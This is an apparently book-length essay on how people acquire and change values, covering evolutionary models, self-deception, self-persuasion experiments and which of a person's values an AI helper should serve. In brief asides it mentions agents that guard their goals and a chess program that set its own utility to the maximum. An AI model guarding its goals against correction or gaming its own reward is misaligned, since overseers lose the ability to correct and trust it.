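"A small chance of recognition" may not be a good description of ordinary life. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that the result depends on signals that are rare but completely reliable. If people instead get signals that carry almost no information about the other person's preferences, the town stays at the worse café, however often the signals come. A tone of voice or a pleasant face is probably more like the weak signals than the reliable ones, though people who have known each other for years may get both.

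### Who meets whom

Hidden preferences lead to plain self-interest only if people meet at random. Alger and Weibull report their own results for populations in which like tends to meet like, as happens among relatives and neighbours. A preference that they call *Homo moralis* is then stable even though nobody can see it:

utility = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other does) + κ × (own payoff if the other did the same as oneself)

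This is self-interest when κ = 0 and a version of Kant's rule of acting as one would want everyone to act when κ = 1. The stable value of κ equals the degree of sorting, which is how much more likely carriers of a rare trait are than other people to meet another carrier. For siblings and a rare dominant gene, it is 1/2. If Nora and Walter were siblings with such preferences, each would bring 2/7 and earn about 0.122, which is more than two self-interested sellers get and much more than two who love selling water.

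Selection favors this gene, but that gives nobody a reason to change her own values. The gene does well because a sister who holds back tends to have a brother who holds back too. If Nora decided to become more moral and Walter couldn't see it, he would bring as much as ever and she would lose money.

*The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) mentions two papers that challenge the result. Newton found that it fails if the degree of sorting can itself evolve. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen found that altruism does at least as well as Kantian morality once people may randomise between actions.

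### The problem of fakes

An obvious objection to all these gains from being seen is that pretending to change would work better than changing. Amos would have done best by only seeming to have a conscience, and a Nora who only pretended to love selling water would earn 0.141 instead of 0.125. Pretenders would then multiply, and Walter would stop believing any of them and go back to bringing 1/3. The sincere Nora's passion would then only reduce her earnings. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) credits the objection to Samuelson, who raised it in 2001 against the whole indirect approach.

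Frank answered that emotions are hard to fake, and Heifetz and colleagues suggest why they might stay that way. Blushing, tense muscles and fast breathing are part of automatic reactions that help in an emergency. A person who could control them at will would lie better but might react too slowly to a predator. In their model, faking gets harder the further appearance departs from the truth. Real distortions persist, and everyone also exaggerates them somewhat. As faking gets easier, the real distortion shrinks towards zero. Frank's answer therefore holds only to the extent that faking is hard, which is more plausible for a blush than for an opinion about unions.

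Another reply is that people who deal with each other repeatedly don't need to read faces. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite theorems by Jordan and by Kalai and Lehrer according to which, under certain conditions, players who keep updating their beliefs sensibly will learn each other's utility functions. Walter can adapt even without learning what Nora wants. Suppose that each morning he brings whatever would have been best against her load of the day before. She earns 0.095 on the first day of her new passion and 0.124 on the second, when he has already cut back.

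A change of values matters most when others try to predict what someone will do, especially in a new situation. If Walter responds only to what Nora did yesterday, Nora could care only about money, bring 1/2 every day, and get the same benefit without changing her values.

One reply does not require preferences to be visible. Most of these models match people at random, but *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu 2023, revised August 2026) lets any two people leave their current partners if they could do better together. People see only each other's labels, which may or may not reveal much about the person. Even so, the type Wang and Wu call parochial does at least as well as any other. Its members get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind, and among themselves they want the largest joint payoff.

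Suppose a parochial woman with an unsuitable partner meets a stranger who may be one of her kind or may be pretending. She gains by leaving her partner if the stranger is genuine, and loses nothing she cares about if he isn't, because her present partner gave her no satisfaction either. So she takes the chance, as do others like her, and they end up together. Someone with broader sympathies has more to lose by taking that chance. Wang and Wu also consider people who want efficient dealings first and a good share for themselves second. They do well when preferences are visible, but when preferences are hidden, the risk of meeting a pretender can keep them in a bad match.

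So the parochial type can survive fakes, but the model assumes that finding a new partner takes no effort. At a small college, a student who has quarrelled with one group of friends has only so many new people to try.

None of these replies establishes how well people read one another's values. Experiments would have to measure that, and the answer may well differ between a colleague's temper, which others can see, and her politics, which she can simply state. The answer matters because, in the theory, a change like Nora's raises her profit by an eighth when others see it perfectly and lowers it by about a seventh when they can't see it at all.

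### Which morals last

Avataneo and colleagues recently studied which moral preferences could survive this kind of selection. They started from moral foundations theory, in which Jonathan Haidt and others trace people's moral judgements to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They turned each concern into a rule that adds a bonus to some outcomes of a two-player, two-action game. Of the two outcomes possible given the other player's action, fairness adds a bonus to the more equal one, and care to the one that is better for the other player. People act on payoff plus bonus, but only the payoff determines who prospers. The main results assume that players see each other's principles, though the paper also extends them to cases where players see those principles imperfectly.

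Fairness was stable in every type of game, and care only in some. Every game has at least two stable principles, so people with different morals can live together without either group driving out the other. In the work on *Homo moralis*, by contrast, everyone ends up moral to the same degree. Together, the five principles account for all stable behaviour, as do certain pairs of them.

In some games, a principle can grow until it outweighs the material payoff entirely and still be stable, a condition that Avataneo and colleagues call moral overdrive. But moral overdrive does not leave the population better off in any game than it would be without any morals.

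In the model, "authority" means wanting to come out ahead of the other player and doesn't involve deference. "Sanctity" means doing what would be best if both players did it, whatever the other player actually does. Under these definitions, the theory predicts more sanctity and less care in societies that rely more on markets. Avataneo and colleagues found support for this when they compared countries in the World Values Survey, but such a comparison can't separate selection from the other ways that living in a market society might change what people care about.

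## How people come to hold socially useful values without intending to

Selection can spread a useful taste through a population without anyone choosing it. But Ruth's views changed within three years, and she never decided to change them. If her concern for the miners grew because it won her friends, something in her responded to the friendship and strengthened the concern without her noticing.

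### A hidden part that sets the goals

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* gives a deliberately simple picture of how this could happen. Wei Dai imagines an agent with two parts. The hidden part, or master, stands for the unconscious mind. Its goals are health, sex, status and power, and they never change. It cannot act or speak. The conscious part, or slave, does both, and the hidden part steers it by giving it pleasure or pain and by rewriting its goals.

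The conscious part wants pleasure, dislikes pain and pursues whatever other goals it has at the time. It normally doesn't know about the hidden part. Pleasure and pain just seem to follow certain events, so it learns to expect them, and its interests sometimes shift for no reason it can find.

The number theorist mentioned earlier has a hidden part that made her obsessed with the subject to gain status. She is being honest when she says she isn't after status. Later her circumstances change, and public life offers more status than mathematics. The hidden part then replaces the obsession, and she has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that she should go into politics and philanthropy. Wei Dai had Bertrand Russell in mind, and later admitted feeling much more empathy with people who make this move.

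The same mechanism would explain why power corrupts. A politician on the way up can truthfully say that she wants power only to help others, because altruism wins supporters and her hidden part has made her altruistic. Once her position is secure, the altruism brings her little, and it fades. The model also accounts for the variety of things that people seem to love for their own sake, from abstract art to model trains. It explains, too, why most people like pleasure but would refuse a life of wire-heading (direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres), often without being able to say why. A wire-headed person has little chance of gaining status or power, so the hidden part would install an aversion to wire-heading.

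Wei Dai wrote the model as a test for anyone who hopes to extract a person's preferences, since it is unclear which part's preferences a helper should serve. Many readers objected to it as an account of how people work. One thought a hidden part seeking status would be unlikely to choose mathematics. Another mentioned Isaac Newton, but someone replied that far too few people gain status from mathematics to explain how much talent goes into it. The model also has trouble explaining why torture hurts if the hidden part can turn pain off whenever that helps.

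Several readers wanted to identify the master with evolution, but evolution cannot observe a student in her third year of college and adjust her goals. Wei Dai replied that the master was a part of the mind and could do this. One of the readers answered that our drives are more like the leftovers of dead masters, since they suited our ancestors' lives and now influence us without any plan. Others objected that the model explains one person's wants by inventing two smaller people who want things.

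These objections are strongest against a hidden part that plans careers. Ruth's case requires much less foresight. She speaks up for the miners at a meeting, people applaud, and it feels good. If whatever feels good becomes a little more attractive each time, three years of applause might change her values the way Wei Dai's hidden part would on purpose.

### Believing one's own publicity

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive others better if they deceive themselves first, because liars give themselves away by signs such as fidgeting or a lack of conviction. This gives a hidden part that wants status a possible reason to change the conscious part's goals rather than have it lie about them. In *If we can’t lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, the AI researcher Christiano (2016) argues that a strong desire to look good, combined with a limited ability to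 lie, can explain many apparent biases. On this view, our conscious beliefs do not exist mainly to track reality, and Christiano thinks this has significant consequences for how we should reason and act.

The idea that self-deception helps people deceive others is odd. If Ruth sincerely believes what she tells her classmates, she may mislead them, but she is not lying. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, argues that it is hard to give a consistent account of how the first supports the second, even on the more modest definitions of self-deception that many philosophers now prefer. The puzzle disappears if Ruth's values have really changed, because then she deceives nobody when she says she cares about the miners.

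Whether a person's values have really changed depends on which part of the mind controls behavior. In Wei Dai's model, the conscious part is in control, so a goal that the hidden part installs will govern what the person does. Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, gives control to the hidden part and leaves the conscious part to do the talking, like a public relations agency that sincerely believes in its client. Alexander's model explains why people so often fail to act on principles they honestly hold, a question Wei Dai left out.

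A person whose deeds never matched her words would soon have no friends, so the hidden part has to allow some principled acts. Alexander says that this depends on how useful it is to have a reputation for the principle, how much the act would strengthen that reputation, and what the act costs. In simple terms, the hidden part allows it when:

(value of others' believing in her) × (rise in their belief) > cost of the act

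Suppose it is worth $200 to Ruth for her classmates to be sure that she cares about the miners. Giving $5 in front of them would raise their confidence from 60 to 70 per cent, which is worth $20 to her. Giving $50 would raise it only to 75 per cent, which is worth $30, so she gives $5.

Under this rule, she would give nothing when nobody was watching. But then her conscious part might notice that she was generous only in front of an audience, and she would become less convincing. Alexander therefore thinks that the hidden part permits some private sacrifices and steers people away from situations that would call for larger ones. He once crossed a street to avoid a beggar, though he could have given money if he wanted to or refused if he didn't. Avoiding the beggar makes sense if refusing would have damaged his belief in his own compassion. The hidden part also benefits if the conscious part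 reasons badly, since someone devoted to the rainforest may then never conclude that she ought to cycle to work.

Alexander's theory fits Ruth if she deceives herself and is busy the week of the strike, while Wei Dai's fits her if she sends the miners large sums anonymously. Both theories could be true of different people, or of the same person about different things.

Alexander's readers were also sceptical. One compared the theory to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once used to save a mistaken model of the heavens, and thought evolution could more easily have made people better liars. Another pointed out that we are unconscious of many things, such as background noise while we read, for reasons unrelated to reputation. A third observed that people sometimes talk openly about selfish goals, and that groups sometimes expel members for conspicuous altruism. Alexander answered that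 he knew of no other theory that explained mental conflict as fully. He also predicted from his theory that the reasons people give for their decisions should match what they do only loosely, and should often look like justifications made up afterwards. That seems right, but many simpler theories predict it too.

### Confidence before an interview

Trivers's claim is easier to test, because experimenters can give some people a reason to persuade others and then see what they privately believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) compare their own study with eight earlier ones of this kind, including an experiment that two of them published in 2019.

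In the main part of the experiment, 288 people in Munich took a ten-minute intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could earn €15 later by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group, and an accurate estimate improved their odds of winning a small prize. Because half of each group is in the top two, the correct average is 50 per cent. People who expected no interview gave an average estimate of 57.8 per cent, and those who expected one gave 62.0 per cent.

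A gap of 4.2 points is small, and it would not have been statistically significant without one unusually modest person in the control group. But the experimenters repeated this part with 400 new people and found a larger gap, 60.8 against 54.4 per cent. They also looked for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or appearing consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

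To find out whether confidence helped, the experimenters gave the candidates a hint about their results before the interviews. The hint was right three times out of four, so some people got unearned good news. In the interview, each candidate said in one sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. Among candidates with the same result, those who had received good news got ratings about 5.7 points higher. The number they stated and their manner contributed roughly equally to this benefit. Interviewers who first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies seemed to respond to real ability and ignore confidence, but the hints in those sessions happened to be right so often that it is hard to separate the two.

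Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others in writing were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could look for information about how they had done, they did so in ways likely to bring good news, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. The effect on confidence was 0.11 standard deviations among 600 online workers, smaller than the 0.31 in the Munich experiments.

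So people come to believe what they would benefit from having others believe, at least about a test they took a few minutes earlier. Neither experiment gave participants a reason to want something new.

### Debaters who draw a side

The debating study bears more directly on values. At international competitions, the organisers announce a motion, assign each team at random to argue for or against it, and give the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, covering 19 motions, just before and just after the debates. Because the assignment was random, any average difference between the two sides must come from it.

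In one debate, the motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also estimated the chance that their side would win in most of the other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and a group that campaigns for free movement. Accurate estimates could win them money, and the charities received real donations.

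| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the motion (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Hearing the other side for an hour did little to bring the debaters' views closer, although they could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as others did, but their confidence shifted just as much. When the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, about four fifths of the gap between the two sides remained.

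The donations are the best evidence here about what people want, and they changed least. The gap before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance, while debaters' existing political leanings made a difference of 0.38 steps. The donation results may understate the effect of the assignment, because the donation question came last and was the most complicated. At the two in-person competitions, where supervision was stricter, the gap before the debate was 0.28 steps and statistically significant. Even so, giving slightly more to a charity for an afternoon is a much smaller change than Ruth's quarrels with her father.

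The field effects are also much smaller, about a fifth of the average in the earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may be because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which opinions shift easily. In a well-known 1995 experiment, people who played the two sides in a mock legal dispute formed self-serving views of what a fair settlement would be. Other researchers who repeated it also found a smaller effect, about half the size of the original.

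An older experiment in the same comparison does not fit well with the idea that attitudes follow advantage. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid $1 for this rated the task 1.8 points higher than people paid nothing, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie, whereas people who lied for $1 felt uneasy and resolved this by deciding that the task wasn't so bad. If so, Ruth may have changed partly because she needed to make sense of speeches she had already given.

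The debaters' behaviour can also be explained without a hidden strategy. They thought up more arguments for their own side, which accounts for part of the effect and suggests that they failed to allow for having searched on only one side. Ruth would have done the same whenever she prepared to speak at a meeting. Still, holding the right beliefs did help, since debaters whose views happened to fit the side they drew received higher scores.

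### How moral conduct earns trust

If a hidden process does give people useful values, moral values should be among the most useful, because others trust people who seem to have them. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models a case in which a person does better by not even considering how burdensome helping would be. One person can find out how burdensome a favour will be before deciding whether to do it. Her partner can see whether she checked, and can end the relationship.

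Suppose that nine favours in ten cost Ruth 2 and the tenth costs 30, and that keeping a certain friend is worth 10 to her. If she checks each time, she will refuse the expensive favour, since 30 is more than 10. Suppose also that the friend gains 5 from each ordinary favour but loses 100 when Ruth lets her down in a crisis. On average she then gets:

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5

She is better off without Ruth. If Ruth never checks, however, a favour costs her on average:

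0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8

That is less than 10, so Ruth gains by being a person who helps without weighing what she gives up, as long as her friend can tell. Someone who loves her friend helps this way without effort.

People seem to respond to this incentive. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* reports two experiments with economic games. In one, people chose whether to learn the exact cost of cooperating, and in the other, the researchers measured how long people spent deciding. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted these people more than those who calculated before cooperating, and they were in fact more trustworthy. People who pay to punish someone for treating others selfishly are also trusted more and are more trustworthy, but people punish less when they can show their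 good character by helping directly.

Moral opinions can earn trust as well. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, ran four studies with 2,086 participants and confirmed an earlier finding that people put more trust in someone who refuses to harm one person to save several than in someone who approves of doing so. The studies also found a weaker preference against people who think that everyone's well-being matters equally, including that of strangers. *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders’ interpersonal trust* reports that people who condemn a wrong earn more trust than those who stay neutral, and that those who stay neutral earn no more trust than those who approve.

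These rewards are less dependable than the early findings suggested. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, note that earlier researchers had used only a few dilemmas, and found that the preference for people who refuse to do harm does not hold in every dilemma. The trust may also be misplaced. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* compared what observers expected with what people did when they had money to share or return. Those who rejected the sacrifice were neither more generous nor more trustworthy than those who accepted it. Unlike rejecting the sacrifice, helping without checking the price was a reliable sign of trustworthiness, perhaps because such help can be expensive, while an opinion about a trapdoor is easy to state.

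Holding a value can earn a person trust even if the value does no good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people contribute to a common project because doing so shows that they will return a favour later. This works whatever the size of the public benefit. The benefit can even be zero, as with some displays of loyalty, as long as the display requires a sacrifice that reveals who can be relied on. This supports the earlier guess that Ruth would have come to love horses if the women at college had admired horsemanship.

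All this research concerns the rewards for seeming to have certain values. A hidden process could change people's values in response to those rewards, but the participants' values may well have stayed the same throughout the experiments.

### Learning from people one admires

The main rival to these theories is that people pick up values from those they admire, much as they pick up an accent. No part of them needs to work out what they will gain from those values. They enjoy being like people who impress them, and after a while they care about the same things. One reader of *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* used a version of this theory to answer the puzzle about mathematics. Human societies have needed people to hunt whales, dig and do many other unnatural things well. A child cannot know which skills her society will need, so it helps to have a general tendency to become obsessed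 with whatever others encourage, though this sometimes produces a mathematician who gains nothing from the obsession.

This account better explains passions that bring no social advantage, and it does not require a hidden part of the mind that understands careers. It can also explain the politician corrupted by power, since a person who gains power also starts spending time with different people. It fits the Bennington women's later lives a little better too. If a hidden part had kept adjusting their goals for status, they should have quickly dropped any opinion that stopped helping their status after graduation, whereas a learned concern could last.

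The two accounts overlap, because copying impressive people probably gives people an advantage on average, and may be common for that reason. The advantage would then explain why Ruth learns from people she admires, but not why she learned this value in particular. The accounts still differ on whether she would have changed as much if nobody had noticed.

An experiment could separate them by borrowing the Munich study's design. Researchers would have all the newcomers to a group spend time with the same people, but lead only half of the newcomers to expect that the people they admired would find out what they cared about. The researchers would then need to track what both halves gave away in secret, preferably for years, whereas the debating study's longest follow-up was one day.

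## Deciding which of a person's values count

Anyone who wants to help Ruth must still decide whether to act on her concern for the miners, whatever caused it. Wei Dai's number theorist, here called Irene, is a good test case. As a girl, Irene wanted to build boats with her brother. At fifteen she won a mathematics competition, people admired her for it, and within a few years she loved number theory for its own sake. She doesn't know that a hidden part of her mind gave her this love to gain status.

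Irene, now forty, has $300,000 to spare and asks an AI system to spend it as she would want. The system could buy her two years without teaching, which she could spend on a problem that only six people care about or on a famous one. It could pay for a television series that would make her well known but leave her little time for research. Or it could buy her a share in her brother's boatyard. The system already has an account of how she came to love mathematics, but it still needs to determine which of her values should guide the spending.

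### The values she has now and the ones she had before

The obvious choice is for the system to act on what Irene values now, because she made the request and will have to live with the result. It would then pay for two years of work on the obscure problem, which she finds more beautiful than the other one.

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* raises an objection to this. If the hidden part replaces mathematics with politics in April, a system that reads her values in May will buy something different from one that reads them in March. Wei Dai thought this randomness seemed wrong. One reader replied that people often want something for its own sake even though chance decided what it would be, and still want it after thinking this over. Romantic love is the clearest case, since a woman who met her husband because she missed a train doesn't usually love him less for that. The reply seems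 right about how a value begins, but it doesn't help if the value is about to end, because two years of research would be a poor gift to someone who will be bored by it in six months.

If Irene's original values count, the money would go to the boatyard. The case for original values is strongest when someone changed on purpose, because she judged the change by her earlier values and meant it to serve them. The machine that came to hate green paperclips is an example. People can also keep pursuing something after it has stopped serving its purpose. A speaker at EA Global (2018), a conference on effective altruism, called this a value trap and imagined someone who goes into finance because they associated a lack of money with a lack of autonomy when they were young. After thirty years of hard work, they realise that they have given up their autonomy.

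Irene made no bargain, and the change did nothing to serve her interest in boats. She isn't in a value trap either, because she doesn't do number theory for the sake of something else.

It is also unclear how far back to go when looking for a person's values. Irene may have wanted to build boats because she looked up to her brother, and before that she mostly wanted sweets. Wei Dai's readers argued about a boy who lives for video games and thinks girls are disgusting. One thought that protecting the boy's values would leave him stuck for ever. Another had been such a boy and was glad to have changed, but said the change had been a disaster, almost like dying, for the person he was fifteen years earlier. Both may be right. Adults wanted different things as children, and few would now spend their savings on what they wanted then.

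A person's original values are also a bad choice to serve when the person changed them as part of a deal. Suppose Amos really came to care about Silas's harvest, and Silas helped him for that reason. If Amos then left his affairs to a system that served his original values, the system would do nothing for Silas, who would have been wrong to trust him. Anyone who knew about the system beforehand would refuse to deal with Amos. So even by his original values, Amos may prefer a system that serves his new ones.

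### The hidden part and the compromise

Wei Dai considered treating Irene as a single agent whose true values are those of the hidden part: health, sex, status and power. Any mind contains routines that pursue subgoals, such as keeping one's balance, and nobody counts those subgoals as the person's true preferences. On this view, Irene's love of number theory is another subgoal, and the system should pay for the television series.

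Wei Dai also gave reasons to favour the conscious part. Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and in the model the hidden part isn't conscious. The conscious part also runs the agent's daily life, and might even escape the hidden part's control. For example, if it were altruistic, it could write and run an altruistic AI before the hidden part had time to remove the altruism.

Some readers doubted that a helper owed the hidden part anything. The reader who compared our drives to the leftovers of dead masters felt no sympathy for those masters. Another asked whether, if the hidden part counts because it shapes what Irene loves, the system would also have to consult the rest of the world, since the hidden part responds to her surroundings. Wei Dai answered that in the model the hidden part's goals stay fixed and only its tactics respond, which gives a reason to consult the hidden part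 but not the rest of the world.

The best way to give the hidden part some weight may be through Irene herself. One reader would count its preferences only as much as the conscious part cares about them. If Irene knows that years without recognition make her miserable, she may choose the famous problem for that reason, and nobody has to count her craving for status separately.

A compromise would treat it as one. Suppose that the two parts score the purchases like this:

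| Purchase | Conscious part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|
| Two years on the obscure problem | 10 | 1 |
| Two years on the famous problem | 7 | 6 |
| Television series | 2 | 10 |
| Share in the boatyard | 1 | 1 |

If the conscious part's scores get a weight of w and the hidden part's get 1 − w, the totals are:

obscure problem: 10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w

famous problem: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w

television series: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

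The system chooses the famous problem when w is between 4/9 and 5/8, the obscure problem when w is higher, and the television series when w is lower. So a compromise gives a sensible-looking answer if the weights are nearly equal, but we need a reason for choosing those weights.

Wei Dai said that the rationale for compromising was unclear and asked readers to supply one. One reader gave the practical reason that the two parts have to live together. The hidden part adjusts Irene's goals slowly and clumsily, and the conscious part suffers because it can't foresee the adjustments. If she held values closer to the hidden part's, it would need to adjust her goals less often, but she would be less attractive to other people, who prefer the company of someone who can honestly deny wanting status. Wei Dai accepted that the two parts have reason to get along from day to day, but asked whether the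 conscious part would still owe the hidden part anything if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI. The reader found it hard to have reliable opinions about such a complete redesign of the mind. So the weights have no basis in the situation where a value learner would need them.

### Whether a strategic origin discredits a value

Much of the doubt about Irene's love of number theory comes from the feeling that a passion she acquired for status isn't really hers. That kind of suspicion makes sense for beliefs. If Irene thinks a bridge is safe only because thinking so made her popular, she should get someone to inspect it, because her popularity has nothing to do with whether the bridge is safe. But her love of number theory isn't a claim about something she could inspect. She may be wrong about whether a proof works, but the history of her passion gives no reason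 to think so.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) points out that when someone says something matters, there is a physical explanation for why they say it, and argues that this doesn't make the thing matter any less. If having a cause discredited a value, every value would be discredited.

Objecting only to values that arose because they brought an advantage would still rule out too much. Frank explained guilt and anger by the advantages they bring, and a taste for fairness survives in the evolutionary models because fair people prosper, so the objection would rule out most of morality along with Irene's mathematics. Restricting it to advantages within a person's own lifetime would still rule out many friendships, because people tend to grow fond of those who are good to them. Irene may have begun to like a colleague because he praised her papers, even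 though twenty years later she would sit up all night with him in hospital.

Sometimes a value's origin does matter. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and sincerely says his reason is that Steve hurts people. This is a rationalisation, and Fred's real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred doesn't include helping him to kill Steve. Fred's own rejection of the motive counts against the plan.

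We can ask the same about Irene. She might learn why she loves number theory, find the explanation funny and go back to her desk. Or she might feel that she has wasted twenty-five years on vanity. The strategic origin would count against her love of the subject only in the second case. The system should still be careful about how she finds out, since a person can lose heart at an unflattering story without good reason.

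### Values that a person endorses

Much therefore depends on what Irene thinks of her own wants. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an influential theory on the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want the craving to have no power over him. Frankfurt thought that the second desire shows what the addict himself wants, and that it doesn't matter how he came to want it.

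On this theory, Irene's love of number theory is fully her own if she wants it to guide her life. Suppose she also checks every evening how many people have cited her, and is ashamed of it. The citations matter to her, so a system that served all her present values would take them into account. One that served only the values she endorses would ignore them and fund her work on the obscure problem even if nobody would read the result.

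*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that data on people's preferences about their preferences could refine the welfare rankings of behavioural economics, because such data add information about what people care about and who they wish to become. It also notes that someone whose preferences change with experience may or may not identify with the change. So a helper who finds that Irene's values have changed still needs to learn whether she identifies with the new ones.

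The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Irene's shame about the citations counts for more than her interest in them, something has to explain why, and a third desire in favour of the shame would raise the same problem again. Frankfurt replied that people can commit decisively to a desire, after which asking about further levels is pointless. He later added that a person's endorsement can rest simply on being satisfied with how she is and having no interest in changing.

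The reply works for ordinary cases, but Irene's hidden part can install any goal. In most people, a hidden part like hers installs an aversion to wire-heading, which is close to being a desire about desires. It could just as easily have given Irene a wish to go on loving mathematics. Her endorsement would then show only that the hidden part had installed the wish along with the love. Frankfurt could accept this and still say that the love is hers. Many people find that harder to accept when another person did the installing.

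### Values with an acceptable history

The philosopher John Christman tried to deal with such cases in 1991 by asking how a desire developed. On his account, Irene's love of number theory is autonomous if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. The account also requires that nothing disabled her ability to reflect, and that she isn't inconsistent or deceiving herself.

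To apply the test, the system could show Irene how her interest grew between the ages of fifteen and twenty, including the applause at each stage and her increasingly rare afternoons at the boatyard. She would probably be embarrassed by parts of it but not wish that anyone had stopped it. But she would be judging the process with a mind it had formed. At fifteen, she might have cried to see how rarely she would visit the boatyard. Christman's conditions rule out drugs and brainwashing, but they can't rule out that a person approves of a process because she loves what it led her to.

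In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster examined the opposite kind of change, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. He called the resulting wants adaptive preferences and asked why society should aim to satisfy wants that have narrowed to fit people's circumstances. He distinguished these preferences, which form without the person's awareness, from wants that people shape deliberately, as when someone trains herself to enjoy the life that is open to her.

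Irene's love of number theory also formed through a process she wasn't aware of, so by this standard it looks suspect. It would look better if she had noticed at fifteen that people admire mathematicians, decided to become passionate about mathematics, and worked at it methodically. This is odd, because most of us would think that calculating Irene less sincere. But Elster was concerned with how free people are, and the calculating Irene at least had a reason she could examine and reject.

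His idea gives a stronger reason to doubt her loss of interest in boats. If her parents told her that girls don't build boats and she then decided that boats were dull, her indifference today is a poor guide to what she would have wanted with more freedom. The system would then have good reason to ask her about the boatyard again, but no new reason to distrust her love of mathematics.

A related approach is to compare how much control people had over the process while it was happening. Irene's colleague Karl loves number theory as much as she does, but he learned to love it at a school that kept boys awake and hungry until they showed enthusiasm. We can object to what happened to Karl without having any opinion of number theory. Irene joined in freely and could have slowed down or stopped at any time. She didn't know what was drawing her on, so she doesn't meet this standard perfectly, but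 few people would do better. Students often take up a subject because they suspect it is worthwhile, long before they can feel why. A helper that distrusted every change it couldn't fully justify would keep them from finding out.

A weakness of all tests of history is that a bad history doesn't show what should replace the value. Karl's school may have wronged him, but he is now sixty and loves number theory. Taking it away would wrong him again. A bad history seems to be a reason to give someone time and new company before doing anything irreversible, but only a weak reason to overrule them.

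### People who choose their own worldview

So far, Irene's values have changed without her choosing them. Economists have also studied people who do choose. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight they give to the worldview they have now and how much to the one they expect to have. In simplified form, with λ (a number between 0 and 1) as the weight on the current worldview, a person scores each possible worldview like this:

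score = (1 − λ) × (value of the life it leads to, judged by that worldview) + λ × (value of the same life, judged by the current worldview)

Suppose that Irene's present worldview rates a life of research at 8 and a life on television at 2. A worldview that prizes public influence would rate them at 3 and 10. If she keeps her present worldview, she will do research, which scores 8. If she switches, she will go on television, and the score is:

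10 × (1 − λ) + 2 × λ = 10 − 8λ

She switches if λ is below 1/4 and otherwise stays as she is. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that a person will keep her worldview if she gives it enough weight and no other worldview rates her present way of life as highly as it does.

With λ = 1 she judges everything by her present values, like the agents that Omohundro expected to guard their goals. She would change those values only if doing so served them, for instance by winning other people's trust. With λ = 0 she adopts whichever worldview will leave her most satisfied, by its own standards, with the life it leads to, like the chess program that set its own utility to the maximum.

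The formula also applies to people with little choice. If Irene would have to do research whatever she valued, the second term is the same for every worldview, and only the first can vary. Unless λ is exactly 1, she will adopt the worldview that would make her enjoy research most. A person could therefore choose what Elster calls adaptive preferences, and she would be happy with the results afterwards.

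A value learner could use Irene's own λ to decide how to weigh her present values against those she might come to have. This would avoid imposing anyone else's view of how much people should change. But λ describes how she makes such choices, and she may make them badly. If her λ were low, a helper that copied it could do very well by persuading her to love whatever she already had, without spending any of the $300,000.

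### What a person would want if she knew more

Irene might also be wrong about the facts. She wouldn't want to spend two years on her obscure problem if she knew that somebody had solved it in 1974 in a journal she has never seen. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that we should go by a person's true preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In a simpler example from Yudkowsky, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A doesn't help him.

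Harsanyi also excluded malice, envy and other antisocial preferences when judging what is good for society. The hidden part's wish for status is close to being one of these, since Irene can rise in rank only if someone else falls.

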